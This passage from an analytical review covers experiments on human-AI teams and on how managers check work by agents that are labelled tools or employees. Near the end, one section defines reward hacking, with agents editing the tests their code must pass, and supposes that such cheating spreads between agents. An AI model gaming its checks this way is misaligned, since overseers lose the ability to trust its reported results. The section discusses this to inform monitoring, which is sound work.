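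Most forecasts about agents' roles are for 2028 or later, but one is already due. Capgemini's *Six in 10 organizations expect AI to be an active team member* (2025) reports a 12-month forecast of AI team members or supervisors. Capgemini asked the question in May 2025, so the 12 months ended in May 2026, or in November 2026 if counted from publication.

Capgemini does not appear to have published a repeat of the question. The closest result is in the Capgemini Research Institute's *Financial institutions accelerate transition to multi-agent AI in drive for bottom-line value* (2026), which reported in November that 59% of financial firms were piloting or deploying systems of several agents and 10% had coordinated them across the enterprise. The match with the forecast of nearly 60% is a coincidence, because the 59% covers one industry and includes pilots, and because several agents can work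 together without any of them belonging to a human team.

The forecast may be impossible to test. While 44% of organisations already reported an AI team member or supervisor, only 30% were fully or partly scaling generative AI. If both figures cover the whole sample, at least 14% had such an AI without scaling generative AI even partly. This suggests that a pilot, or even a chatbot, was enough to count, in which case reaching 60% would not mean very much.

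### Better questions

A good survey of agents' roles would ask what the software does and leave the labels to the analysts.

| Question | What the answer would show |
|---|---|
| In the last two weeks, did any AI software send a message, change a record or spend money without a person starting that action? | Whether the firm has an agent that acts unprompted, whatever it calls it |
| How many people can give it work? | Whether it is one person's assistant or a team's |
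| Which actions may it take without approval, and up to what amount? | Its formal authority |
| Who answers for its mistakes? | Whether it has a named owner |
| Of its last 100 pieces of work, how many did someone check against the original documents, and how many did they correct? | Whether people oversee it or just sign |
| What will these answers be in six months? | A forecast that someone can score |

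The surveyor should question an executive and someone who works with the agent separately, since a finance director, for example, may believe that a clerk makes checks the clerk has no time for. The sample should include small firms and firms without agents, and the surveyor should ask the same firms the same questions, with the same wording, six months later.

The Census Bureau is well placed to ask businesses about AI agents. It plans to repeat the AI supplement and move three AI questions into its regular survey, according to Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026), a training company's summary of an official notice. The three questions cover generative AI use and AI's effects on total staff and on new employees, but not what agents may do. Only firms that use AI will have to answer them, and questions about agents could follow the same rule. If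 117,000 businesses responded again and a quarter used AI, about 29,000 would answer the questions about agents, more than ten times as many as in the MIT-BCG survey.

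## Experiments on the performance of blended teams

Surveys can show how many executives expect to have AI colleagues, but not whether those colleagues improve the work. Experiments can test this by comparing how similar people do the same task with and without AI. This section covers experiments on blended teams, which are working groups made up of people and one or more AI agents. But few of these experiments have followed a team for longer than a day, and in many the AI only gives advice.

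### Better than people, worse than the best

The usual starting point is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. Vaccaro and colleagues call the result augmentation if the combination beats people alone, and synergy if it beats both people alone and AI alone.

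They illustrate the difference with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, who gave people AI predictions of the same accuracy on different tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The bird-watchers and the AI achieved synergy, meaning that they did better together than either did alone. On the hotel reviews, people and the AI achieved only augmentation, meaning that people did better with the AI than without it, but not better than the AI alone. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but it would have been more accurate without them.

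The average result resembled the one for hotel reviews. Combinations of people and AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread), but worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.23. The result depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54.

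Creative work looked more promising. Tasks in which people chose between set options showed a loss of 0.27, while tasks in which they created something, such as a text or an image, showed a gain of 0.19. The difference was statistically significant, but the gain itself was not, because it was based on only 34 of the 370 results.

These experiments are a poor guide to current agents. Most of the AI systems were not generative, about 85% of the results came from tasks that involved choosing between options, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Only three experiments divided the task in advance, so that the person and the AI each did a separate part. Their average result was positive, but three experiments are too few to rule out chance.

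### Why a strong model is hard to improve on

Simple arithmetic explains part of the difference between the birds and the hotel reviews. Suppose an AI is right a share a of the time. A reviewer corrects a share d of its wrong answers, but also overturns a share f of its right ones. Together they are right a × (1 − f) + (1 − a) × d of the time. This is better than the AI alone only if

d / f > a / (1 − a).

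If the AI is right 73% of the time, a reviewer must be at least 2.7 times as likely to overturn a wrong answer as a right one to avoid lowering accuracy. At 90% accuracy she must be at least 9 times as likely, and at 98%, 49 times. The invoice reviewer in the earlier example rejected 40% of wrong invoices and 10% of correct ones, a ratio of 4. She would raise the accuracy of a 73% AI to 76.5% but lower that of a 90% AI to 85%. As an AI improves, a reviewer who used to raise its accuracy can therefore start to lower it, even if she reviews as well as before.

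But a firm may care about more than accuracy. By the standard of the meta-analysis, this reviewer and the 90% AI show a loss, although she saves the firm money by stopping costly errors. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly note that it may be worth including people in decisions about medical scans and bail if they prevent rare but very serious errors. A lack of synergy is therefore not enough reason to remove an approval step.

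### Newer models, similar averages

The 2024 result might have reflected the weakness of older systems, so the same researchers repeated the exercise with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) sets up a meta-analysis that updates itself as new studies appear.

| | 2024 meta-analysis | October 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
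| Compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Experiments behind the second comparison | 106 | 54 |

The margins of error overlap, so generative AI has not clearly made combinations of people and AI better or worse by this measure. Only 54 of the 451 experiments in the update tested the AI alone. The rest can show that AI helped people, but they cannot show whether the AI would have done just as well without them.

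The update was itself produced by people and AI agents working together. AI agents searched for the papers, decided which to include and extracted the numbers, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The researchers describe this as a sanity check and want larger independent audits. They included only peer-reviewed experiments, so the AI models tested were often old by the time the results could be included.

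The most useful new finding is that combinations of people and AI did better, by both comparisons, when each handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation across experiments that differed in many other ways, and Vaccaro and colleagues tested several features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests. The finding still fits the arithmetic above, because people who do their own part of a task have fewer chances to overturn the AI's correct work.

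Another possibility is that people in these experiments never had a chance to learn when to trust the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants received feedback on whether their answers were right. When participants saw the AI's explanations but received no feedback, the human–AI combination scored 0.31 below the better of the human or the AI alone. With both explanations and feedback, it scored 0.30 above, although the margin of error included zero.

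None of the papers varied feedback within a single experiment, so another difference between the studies may explain their different results. If feedback is the cause, many offices resemble the studies with worse results, because reviewers see an agent's explanations but seldom learn which errors they let through.

### People paired with people or with agents

In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, Ju and Aral (2025) tested AI agents that were closer to team members than to assistants that give advice and wait. In October 2024 they recruited US adults online and randomly gave each of them a partner for 40 minutes, either another person or an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Their analysis covers 2,234 people, who made 11,024 advertisements for a think tank's annual report.

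Partners chatted and edited the same advertisement in a shared workspace. Every ten seconds, the software prompted the agent to decide whether to act. The agent could send a message, rewrite the text, or choose or generate an image, but only the person could submit the finished ad. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was human, but in a survey afterwards, 94.5% of those with an agent correctly identified their partner as an AI.

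| Outcome | Partner was a person | Partner was an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ads per person | 3.9 | 5.8 |
| Ads per team | 7.6 | 5.8 |
| Share of text written by the partner | 50% | 58% |

People working with an agent each produced 50% more ads than people working with another person, but a team of one person and an agent produced 24% fewer ads than a team of two people. An employer paying both people would care more about output per person, and one with a deadline might care more about the team's total output.

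Neither figure measures how much the agent helped, because nobody in the experiment worked alone. One person working alone might also have made 5.8 ads in 40 minutes. Two people had to discuss what they wanted and both confirm each submission, while someone with an agent could submit at any time. Some of the difference is therefore probably due to the time two people took to agree.

Having an agent also changed how people worked. Those who had one sent 56% more messages and made 73% fewer direct edits to the text, tending to ask for changes instead of making them themselves. More of their messages were about the task, and fewer were social or emotional.

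A separate group of 1,168 people rated the ads on a seven-point scale. Text by people working with agents scored 0.32 points higher, and their images scored 0.14 points lower. Ads made with agents also had more similar wording. This similarity would matter to a firm that wants to try 50 different ideas, but hardly to one that needs a single good ad.

Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social network X, where users saw them nearly five million times. Ads made with agents did not differ significantly from the others in how often people clicked, what each click cost or how long people read the report. Ads with better text did get more clicks, and the researchers estimate that the agents' advantage in text raised the click rate by about 1%. Since only 0.14% of views led to a click, that is roughly one extra click for every 65,000 views.

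They also argue that people working with agents did better if their messages kept to the task. The evidence is correlational, so people who write focused messages may just be better at making advertisements. It is also stronger for quality than for quantity. Their estimates imply that someone whose messages were all about the task would produce only about half an ad more than someone whose messages never were.

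### Matching an agent's personality to a person's

The researchers had instructed each agent in this experiment to show a high or low level of each of five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. *Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) analyses how these traits combined with those of the 1,258 people who had worked with an agent. The paper uses the same sessions as the comparison with human pairs, so it does not independently confirm that comparison's results.

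The three largest effects were all harmful.

| Person | Agent | Effect on rated quality (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | Conscientious | −0.39 |
| Conscientious | Agreeable | −0.29 |
| Neurotic | Conscientious | −0.26 |

These are contrasts between people at opposite ends of a trait's scale, so the effect on most people would be smaller. Some pairings helped, such as conscientious people with conscientious agents, who produced better text and images. Neither similar nor opposite personalities consistently worked best.

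In the three worst pairings, the agents questioned their partners slightly less and followed directions slightly more. Ju and Aral suggest that this compliance may have lowered quality. If so, a mildly annoying agent could be a better colleague than a pleasant one that never objects. But the personality instructions changed the agents' language only a little, and no pairing had a statistically reliable effect on how participants rated the teamwork.

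A firm could not do much with these results yet. They apply to one task and one model, and Ju and Aral say that the good and bad pairings were not fully predictable. They also didn't test matching each person with an agent chosen to suit them. To estimate that pairing could improve click rates by 2.7%, they multiplied the largest effect on quality by the association between text quality and clicks.

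### One person with AI against two without

Unlike the advertising experiment, an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble included people working alone. Dell’Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues randomly assigned 791 of the company's professionals to work alone or in pairs, with or without generative AI (*The Cybernetic Teammate*, 2026; first circulated as a working paper in 2025). Each pair had one person from research and development and one from the commercial side. Participants spent a day on real product problems from their own business units, and the best proposals went to the units' leaders.

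Individuals with AI produced solutions about as good as those of pairs without it. AI also seemed to supply some of the knowledge a colleague would have brought. Researchers without AI tended to propose technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but both groups made more balanced proposals when they used it. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing the working paper, that pairs with AI performed best.

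Although the paper's title uses the word "teammate", the AI in this experiment was a tool that people used. It had no role of its own in the company and no standing access to the company's systems. The result is therefore evidence that AI can replace some of the benefits of a second person on an early product idea, but not that an agent could take over that person's job, which presumably includes much more than a day of brainstorming.

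Dell’Acqua and colleagues also found that AI mainly improved the ideas people generated and helped much less with choosing between them. This suggests a sensible division of labour in which people select from ideas that AI proposes. However, none of the four groups consisted of AI alone, so the experiment could not measure how much the people's selection added.

### When a protocol gets in the way

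If coordination is the problem, a firm might try telling people exactly how to work with AI. Farach and colleagues at Microsoft tested this on 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., all of whom had Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot. They randomly divided 194 pairs into two equal groups and gave each pair 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for adopting AI in their part of the business.

One group could work however it liked. The other had to follow a protocol:

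1. Meet in a video call.
2. Talk through the plan, producing a transcript.
3. Ask Copilot to write the first draft from the transcript.

The protocol group did much worse. Only 71 of its 97 pairs produced a document, compared with 93 of 97 in the other group. Its documents scored 10.7 out of 22 on average, compared with 15.6 for the other group's. Even on the assumption most favourable to the protocol group about the pairs that produced nothing, it scored 3.3 points lower.

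The protocol may not explain all of the difference. The free group worked in the morning and the protocol group in the afternoon, so any problem with the afternoon session would look like an effect of the protocol. An AI model graded the documents and tended to give longer ones higher scores, and the free group wrote 63% more words. Adjusting for length removes about a third of the difference. Human graders who checked a sample found a difference in the same direction.

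Many pairs also did not follow the protocol. Of those that submitted a document and described how they had worked, 22 met and used Copilot together, 17 met but used it separately, and 23 could not meet. The pairs that followed the instructions averaged 12.5 points, and those that could not meet averaged 12.3. Writing from a transcript therefore can't be the whole explanation, because the pairs that never met had no transcript. They may have lost time trying to connect, or something else may have gone wrong that afternoon.

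The experiment is still a useful warning about the time and effort that coordination takes. Each step of the protocol had to work before the next could begin, and a failed call could use up much of the 30 minutes, whereas the pairs that worked freely could start writing straight away. Copilot also had to draft from what the two people said aloud, although they knew far more about their departments than they could say in a short conversation.

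Despite this difference, the two groups gave similar answers about how productive they had felt, how helpful Copilot had been and whether they would use it again. This is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask people how well they work with AI.

Later that day, everyone wrote a second document alone. The protocol group was first trained to treat AI as a "thought partner", a phrase Microsoft also used in its workforce survey. The other group learned about Copilot's features. The protocol group averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the other group 17.3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Since 68% of all documents got full marks, any effect of the training would have been hard to detect.

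Of the documents written after the partnership training, 77% got full marks, compared with 62% in the other group. But the researchers chose this comparison after seeing the scores, and 55% of the training group submitted nothing, compared with 37% of the other group. The participants who submitted may have been the most able or motivated. The training group's views of AI also became more positive, but the researchers think this was probably a recovery from the frustrating first task.

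### Simulated colleagues

Real teams are expensive to study. *Searching for Synergy in Shared Workspace Human-AI Collaboration* (Kotalwar, Das and Rosé, 2026) replaced the people with AI models instructed to act like people. An agent worked alone or with one or two of these simulated colleagues on 38 archaeology problems, such as finding the century in which copper first peaked in a set of records. One colleague had the profile of a data analyst and the other that of a researcher. An AI model scored each submitted conclusion from 0 to 1.

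The researchers compared 13 arrangements, running each three times on every problem, for a total of 1,482 sessions. Some teams had only a shared workspace. Others first built a shared memory, a written record of who knew what, who would do what and what evidence the answer needed. These teams also decided which actions needed approval and from whom.

| Team | Workspace only | With shared memory and approval steps |
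|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 0.71 | Not applicable |
| Agent and data analyst | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Agent and researcher | 0.68 | 0.73 |
| Agent and both | 0.63 | 0.76 |

Adding both colleagues to the basic workspace lowered the average score from 0.71 to 0.63, even though the larger team did more work and sent more messages. Adding shared memory and approval steps raised it to 0.76. Each average has a standard error of about 0.05 to 0.07, so the improvement in the three-member team is fairly convincing, but its small lead over an agent working alone could be due to chance.

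In one of the copper sessions, the simulated data analyst rightly asked for broader evidence, but the agent was not required to act on the request and did not. The agent used the wrong method and submitted the 9th century BCE, when the correct answer was the 35th century BCE. In a session with approval steps, the analyst checked the method before the agent wrote its conclusion, and the team got a well-supported answer.

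In the three-member team, neither addition did as well alone as the two did together. The team scored 0.69 with shared memory alone and 0.64 with only approval steps that the researchers had assigned in advance. Approval steps seem to help most when the team has worked out who is competent to approve what. The comparison is imperfect, because in the best version the team also chose the approvers itself. Coordination also tripled the number of messages per session, from about 6 to 18.

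The agent and its simulated colleagues all ran on the same model, DeepSeek V3.2, so the "data analyst" had instructions to concentrate on data but no training or experience that the agent lacked. A real archaeologist might know that a column of figures is unreliable, but a simulated one could identify the problem only from knowledge the agent also had.

Simulated people also have no other work, so they do not leave approval requests unread for days. They do not feel awkward about rejecting a colleague's work, or start approving requests unopened after handling dozens in an afternoon. The results therefore can't show how carefully people would use such approval steps. Kotalwar and colleagues recommend using simulations to find ideas worth testing on people, and say that their own findings need such tests before anyone relies on them where the stakes are high.

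### Which results depend on the model

The advertising experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Current models are far stronger, so the experiment's findings about quality are the most likely to be out of date. GPT-4o wrote well but judged images badly, and the people who worked with it produced better text and worse images as a result. A model that judges images better could remove that trade-off without any change in how the team works.

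In work where people mainly accept or reject an AI's answers, a stronger model also makes it harder for the team to outperform the AI working alone. The average loss in the meta-analyses could therefore grow as AI improves, even if AI keeps making people more productive.

Coordination problems depend less on the model. Every team in the simulations used the same one, so a stronger model can't explain why some teams did better. A better version of Copilot also wouldn't have helped two Gap employees who could not connect to each other. It might have made their meeting unnecessary, though, since a firm can sometimes solve a coordination problem by involving fewer people. Roughly this happened at Procter & Gamble, where individuals using AI performed as well as pairs.

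The evidence on how to divide tasks is the thinnest, because few experiments have given people and AI separate parts of the same job and compared the result with other arrangements. A division based on ability may not last if the model improves, as when people choose the images because the model is bad at it. A division based on who has the relevant information is more durable. For example, when the agent Heath Ledger finds that a supplier has charged $210 for a $190 chair, the budget owner may remember agreeing to the higher price on the phone. Even a much better model would have to ask her, unless somebody had written that down where the agent could read it.

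## Experiments on how people delegate to agents and check them

When people mainly accept or reject an agent's work, the result depends on how well they check it. In theory, what their firm calls the software that wrote a document shouldn't affect how they check it. Wiles and colleagues, one researcher at Boston University and three at BCG's research institute, tested this on working managers.

### Who lists agents on a chart

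In a January 2026 survey of 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance, mostly in the United States, 31% said their organisation's leaders presented AI as a teammate or employee. 23% said their company listed AI agents on its organisation charts, work charts or both. A work chart can show who carries out each step of a process, such as handling invoices, so some of these agents may be listed without having a manager above them.

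The 23% is a share of managers. The share of firms is probably much lower, because a fifth of the respondents worked for organisations with more than 10,000 people, which were more likely to list agents. The published breakdown implies that roughly 35% of managers at these organisations said yes, compared with 15% at those with up to 100 people.

Many organisations also described AI in several ways at once. Among managers whose organisation chart included agents, 51% said leaders presented AI as a teammate, and 76% said leaders presented it as a tool.

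### One set of documents, three authors

About a week later, 857 of the managers came back for an experiment, and 813 of them passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents with planted errors. Human resources managers got job descriptions and finance managers got budget documents. The documents were the same for everyone in a field, but Wiles and colleagues randomly varied what they told managers about who had drafted them.

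| Group | What the managers read |
|---|---|
| AI tool | You drafted these with an AI tool that you recently started using |
| AI employee | Your AI employee, ALEX-3, drafted these. It joined your team six months ago as a direct report and is on the organisational chart |
| Human employee | Your employee, Alex, drafted these. Alex joined your team six months ago as a direct report and is on the organisational chart |

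These stories differ in more than the label. In the first, the manager made the drafts herself with unfamiliar software, and in the second, a subordinate with six months in the job made them. A sensible manager might check the tool's output more carefully just because the tool is new. ALEX-3 and Alex have the same position and time on the team, so comparing those two groups is a fairer test of whether it matters that the employee is an AI.

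Some participants also missed what they had been told about who drafted the documents. When asked afterwards, about 24% of the tool group and 11% of the AI employee group answered incorrectly, which would tend to hide differences between the groups.

### Measuring checking and buck-passing

The main measure of checking is the F1 score, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of the planted errors that a manager flagged. Precision is the share of her flags that marked real errors. Then

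F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

If the documents contain 20 errors and a manager flags 12 passages, 8 of them correctly, her recall is 40%, her precision is 67% and her F1 score is 0.50. Flagging every line would raise her recall to 100% but sharply lower her precision.

F1 scores exist for 713 of the 813 managers. The measure excludes managers who flagged nothing, though firms would especially want to know about them. The share of managers who submitted no review did not differ reliably between the groups.

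Wiles and colleagues also asked managers whether they wanted someone else to review the documents. Nearly everyone said yes (97% of the tool group) when the choice didn't affect their reward tickets, so the researchers asked again with tickets at stake. Managers who requested a review gained three tickets if they had caught fewer than half of the errors and lost three if they had caught more than half. Those who didn't request one neither gained nor lost tickets.

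Let q be her own estimate of the chance that she caught fewer than half. Asking is then worth 3q − 3(1 − q) = 3(2q − 1) tickets on average, so she should ask if q is above one half. When asking could lose them tickets, 46% of the tool group asked. In an office, the extra work of a second review usually falls on the colleague who does it, so requests there may look more like those in the free version.

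Finally, managers divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system, the organisation's leaders and anyone else.

### No difference on average

Across all the managers, the AI employee label made no detectable difference to how well they checked. The tool group's F1 score averaged 0.48, and the AI employee group's was 0.003 lower. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.04 to 0.03, which rules out a large average effect. In the AI employee group, requests for costly review were 2 points higher and the responsibility managers took on themselves was 1.5 points lower, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

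All three groups missed most of the errors. Average recall was 41% in the tool group and almost exactly the same in the other two. The time limit was tight, and managers with a whole morning would presumably do better, but these were experienced people who regularly review this sort of document. A firm deciding whether to rely on an approval step should probably worry about how many errors reviewers miss before it worries about the label.

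The label did affect some opinions. In the tool group, 58% said they would be comfortable managing an AI employee, and reading about ALEX-3 raised that share by 11 points. The label had much less effect on how much authority managers would grant. About 43% of the tool group would let an assistant like theirs make at least some decisions without human intervention. That share was 6 points higher for the AI employee, a difference that could be due to chance, and 23 points higher for the human.

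### Managers who already have AI employees

The results differ for managers whose organisations already list agents on an organisation chart. Each figure in the table is the tool group's average plus the estimated effect of the label, so the figures are approximate.

| Managers whose organisations list agents | AI tool | AI employee | Human employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
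| Requested costly review | 50% | 72% | 36% |
| Responsibility assigned to self | 51 | 42 | 57 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | 19 | 27 | 0 |

The F1 score fell by about 7 points, or 16%, when the drafts were labelled as coming from an AI employee rather than a tool. Recall fell from 37% to 30%, and requests for another review rose by 22 points, or 44%. Elsewhere, managers barely reacted to the label, and their F1 scores were, if anything, slightly higher for the AI employee.

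The figures come from a March 2026 draft. In *The hidden cost of calling your AI agent an employee*, Dunham (2026) reports the same 16% from the version published on 1 July. By November, Wiles and colleagues were giving 17%, a difference too small to matter.

In these organisations, managers scored higher on drafts from Alex, the human employee, than on those from ALEX-3, the AI employee. They also asked for less help with Alex's drafts and took more of the responsibility. This shows that they were not just relaxing because somebody else had done the work. Wiles and colleagues conclude that an AI employee has a distinct position, in which managers delegate to it as they would to a person but don't supervise it like one.

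These managers were also more likely to consider themselves careful. In the earlier survey, 66% of managers at organisations with listed agents said they reviewed AI-generated content more thoroughly, compared with 59% at other organisations.

### How far to trust the subgroup

The subgroup is small. If 23% of the managers in the experiment worked at organisations with listed agents, it had about 187 people, or roughly 60 per story, and only about 55 of those 60 had an F1 score. Bedard (2026) planned for about 260 people per story in the study's public registration, *AI Framing and Review Behavior*. That is enough to estimate the average effects, but the sample was not meant to be split this way.

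Wiles and colleagues' graphs show 90% intervals, which are about a sixth narrower than the usual 95% intervals. The table below uses their standard errors to give 95% intervals for how much more the AI employee label mattered where agents were on a chart than where they weren't.

| Outcome | Difference in the label's effect (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| F1 score | −8.4 | −16.0 to −0.8 |
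| Requested costly review | +25.1 | +8.0 to +42.2 |
| Responsibility assigned to self | −9.8 | −20.1 to +0.4 |
| Responsibility assigned to the AI system | +6.7 | −0.7 to +14.2 |

The increase in requests for review is the best-supported result. The interval for the fall in the F1 score only just excludes zero, and the interval for the shift in responsibility includes it. This is a problem because the shift in responsibility is supposed to explain the other two results.

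Wiles and colleagues' second test is the same regression with the human employee as the baseline instead, so it produces the same differences for these outcomes and adds no independent support.

It is also unclear whether Wiles and colleagues planned to split the managers by chart or to measure responsibility as an outcome. The public part of their registration mentions neither, though the full analysis plan is not public and may include them. They had registered a different split as their main one. Splitting by chart was still sensible, since calling software an employee should mean more where the organisation treats it as one. They also split the managers by daily AI use, by industry and by firm size, and none of these splits reproduced the pattern, which counts against the idea that the chart merely stands in for large technology companies. But someone who tries four independent splits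 has a 19% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference in a given outcome by luck.

Even if the effect is real, the experiment does not show that putting an agent on the chart causes it. Wiles and colleagues randomised the story about ALEX-3, but the managers' employers had already drawn up their charts. Organisations that list agents may differ in other ways, such as having looser review or better agents. Managers who have worked with a reliable AI employee might reasonably check the next one less. A firm that took its agent off the chart might therefore see no improvement.

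The subgroup result is best treated as a plausible finding that needs repeating with several hundred such managers.

### Can a second reviewer make up the difference?

Wiles told Dunham that managers were "just kind of kicking it down the road". In the later version of the paper, Wiles and colleagues call this a "hot potato" effect and note that a request for review "creates a record that the manager did not sign off alone".

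A more charitable explanation is that these managers requested review because they knew they had done badly. Wiles and colleagues checked whether managers requested review when they had caught fewer than half of the errors and declined it when they had caught more. In organisations with listed agents, the AI employee label raised the share who made the right choice by about 17 percentage points. Part of this increase is automatic, because managers caught well under half of the errors on average, so most would have been right to request review whether or not they knew it. Still, the extra requests mostly came from managers who should have requested review under the experiment's rules.

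The extra reviews might even have cancelled out the weaker checking. Wiles and colleagues did not observe any second review, but suppose that a second reviewer catches 37% of the remaining errors and that requests for a second review are unrelated to how many errors the first manager missed.

- With the AI tool, the manager catches 37 of 100 errors. Half the time, a colleague catches 37% of the other 63, which adds about 12 on average. The total is 49.
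- With the AI employee, the manager catches 30. A colleague now looks 72% of the time and catches 37% of the other 70, which adds about 19. The total is again 49.

The firm ends up with the same quality and pays for 22 more reviews per 100. If the second reviewer is just as lax about an AI employee's work and catches only 30%, the total falls to 45. It falls further if the second reviewer assumes the first one read everything.

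### Felt and enforceable responsibility

Wiles and colleagues use the term "accountability wedge" for the gap between who people feel is responsible and whom an organisation can hold responsible. In the subgroup, managers gave the AI employee 27 of the 100 points of responsibility. If a bad budget goes out, a person will have to answer for those 27 points, and that person may not have expected to.

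Krass, in *Adding AI to the Org Chart?*, describes a manager whose organisation has an agent named Kevin. When something goes wrong, people ask why Kevin made a mistake. Similarly, Wiles told Dunham that people who find an error in a spreadsheet think they made it, but if everyone called the spreadsheet Steve, they might come to think that Steve did.

The experiment gives little support to another explanation Wiles has suggested, that managers trust an AI employee more because they assume the organisation wouldn't have given them a bad one. Managers who thought the work was good should have been more confident about signing it off, but those in the subgroup were no more confident about signing off ALEX-3's documents than the tool's.

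A third, less discussed possibility is that the managers were right. If the technology department chose the agent, configured it and fixes it, a finance manager may correctly believe that her employer won't blame her for its errors. One manager interviewed by Wiles and colleagues said the fault is "not on you as a human, it's on the technology". Other organisations may not have assigned responsibility. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports on a Wharton study in which managers said it was unclear who should be held responsible when AI systems fail. In either case, changing the agent's name would do little, and the organisation would have to decide who answers for the agent and tell that person.

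Wiles and colleagues recommend pairing every agent with a named owner, setting minimum standards for review and making sure that second reviews don't replace careful first ones. The advice is sensible, but none of the three stories included a named owner, so the experiment did not test it. The researchers also did not vary the time limit, warn managers about errors or pay them for each error they found. In a follow-up, researchers could tell half of the managers that they are personally responsible for ALEX-3's mistakes, and test whether that half catches more of them.

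### How the result lost its subgroup

The finding that managers check AI employees less carefully comes from a subgroup, but many people will have heard it as a finding about managers in general. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), which summarises a Harvard Business Review article, reports an 18% drop without mentioning the subgroup. O’Donnell's *AI agents are not your “coworkers”* (2026) repeats the 18% as a finding about people in general, and Rogelberg's *Adding AI ’employees’ is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also presents the effects as applying to everyone in the AI employee group.

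Reporters are not mainly to blame, because Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, who include all four of the paper's authors, summarised the experiment for business readers without saying that the effects appeared in the subgroup and that there was little evidence of them elsewhere. The abstract for a talk by Wiles, published as the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *IDE Lunch Seminar with Emma Wiles* (2026), does include this. Some journalists also reported it correctly, including Dunham, Krass and the New York Times reporter behind The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026).

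Rogelberg also reports that people assigned an AI employee were 7% more concerned about AI replacing them and trusted their organisation's use of AI 10% less. In the March draft, the label had no detectable effect on worries about job security. In the survey, though, managers whose leaders called AI a teammate were more worried and less trusting. That is a correlation, and those leaders may have given their staff other reasons to worry.

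### When AI makes managers more suspicious

Knowing that someone used AI sometimes makes people more vigilant. *Remember When Bosses Were Forcing Their Workers to Use AI?* (Tangermann, 2026) describes experiments led by Samuel Meyers of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, in which supervisors decided whether to trust an employee's report. They knew whether the employee had used AI but did not judge the quality of the work. Employees who hadn't used AI had a 68% chance of being trusted, compared with 24% for those who had.

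This effect is far bigger than any in the ALEX-3 experiment, and it is in the direction of more suspicion. But the experiments measured different things. Meyers and colleagues asked about trust in a person and gave supervisors no errors to find, and a supervisor who distrusts a report may still not check it well. It may also matter that a supervisor can blame an employee who used AI for taking a shortcut, whereas no particular person is accountable for ALEX-3's work.

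### Good news and the decision to delegate

Buteau's *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* describes an experiment on whether information about AI's performance changes company founders' willingness to delegate to it. Some founders received optimistic information and others received pessimistic information. Those who received the optimistic information estimated AI's performance about 5 percentage points higher than the others did, and their willingness to delegate to AI alone was about 4 points higher.

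Willingness to delegate changed by only four points because the information barely changed the founders' estimates of performance. If the information affected delegation only through those estimates, each extra point of expected performance raised willingness to delegate by about 0.8 points, which is quite a strong response.

Founders' beliefs about AI performance also left most of the differences in their willingness to delegate unexplained. Among those who thought AI matched people on about half of customer-service enquiries, some were much more willing than others to let it work alone. The condition for when a check is worthwhile suggests why this can be reasonable. Two founders can agree on the error rate but disagree about how much damage an error would do, because one sells phone cases and the other medical equipment. They may also differ in how much they like being in control, which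 the condition doesn't include. These results may not apply to salaried managers, who, unlike founders, often don't bear the loss from a bad decision to delegate.

So two managers with the same agent and the same performance figures may give it very different amounts of freedom. A firm that wants them to be consistent will have to set the limits itself.

### If agents copied one another's cheating

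In each of these experiments, a person judges work from a single source. When several agents work together, checking them one at a time could miss a problem that develops between them, such as reward hacking that spreads from agent to agent. Reward hacking means getting a good score by gaming the test instead of doing the task, for example by editing the tests that a program is supposed to pass.

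Suppose a firm finds that 2% of its 200 agents cheat when working alone, so it expects 4 cheats. Suppose also that 40% cheat if they can see a teammate doing it. If half of the agents can see a teammate cheating, about 42 would cheat, even though their models and instructions are the same. In a case like this, an agent's record from working alone would be a poor guide to what it does in a group.

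Spot checks would also have to change if cheating spreads between agents. A reviewer who catches one agent cheating should next check the agents that could see it, since they might already have copied what it did. In a shared channel, where every agent can read what the others post, that could mean checking all of them. Correcting the one piece of work and continuing to sample at random would be enough only if agents' faults were independent.

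A firm could give this job to another agent, but AI reviewers have biases too. The Star describes 2025 research in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which several language models rated human writing poorly. A later paper found that AI models screening CVs favoured those written with AI's help. Neither result is about finding errors, so an agent might still be good at catching a wrong total in another agent's budget. Before relying on a reviewing agent, a firm should plant some errors and count how many the agent finds, as Wiles and colleagues did with the managers.

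## Studies of agents at work inside organisations

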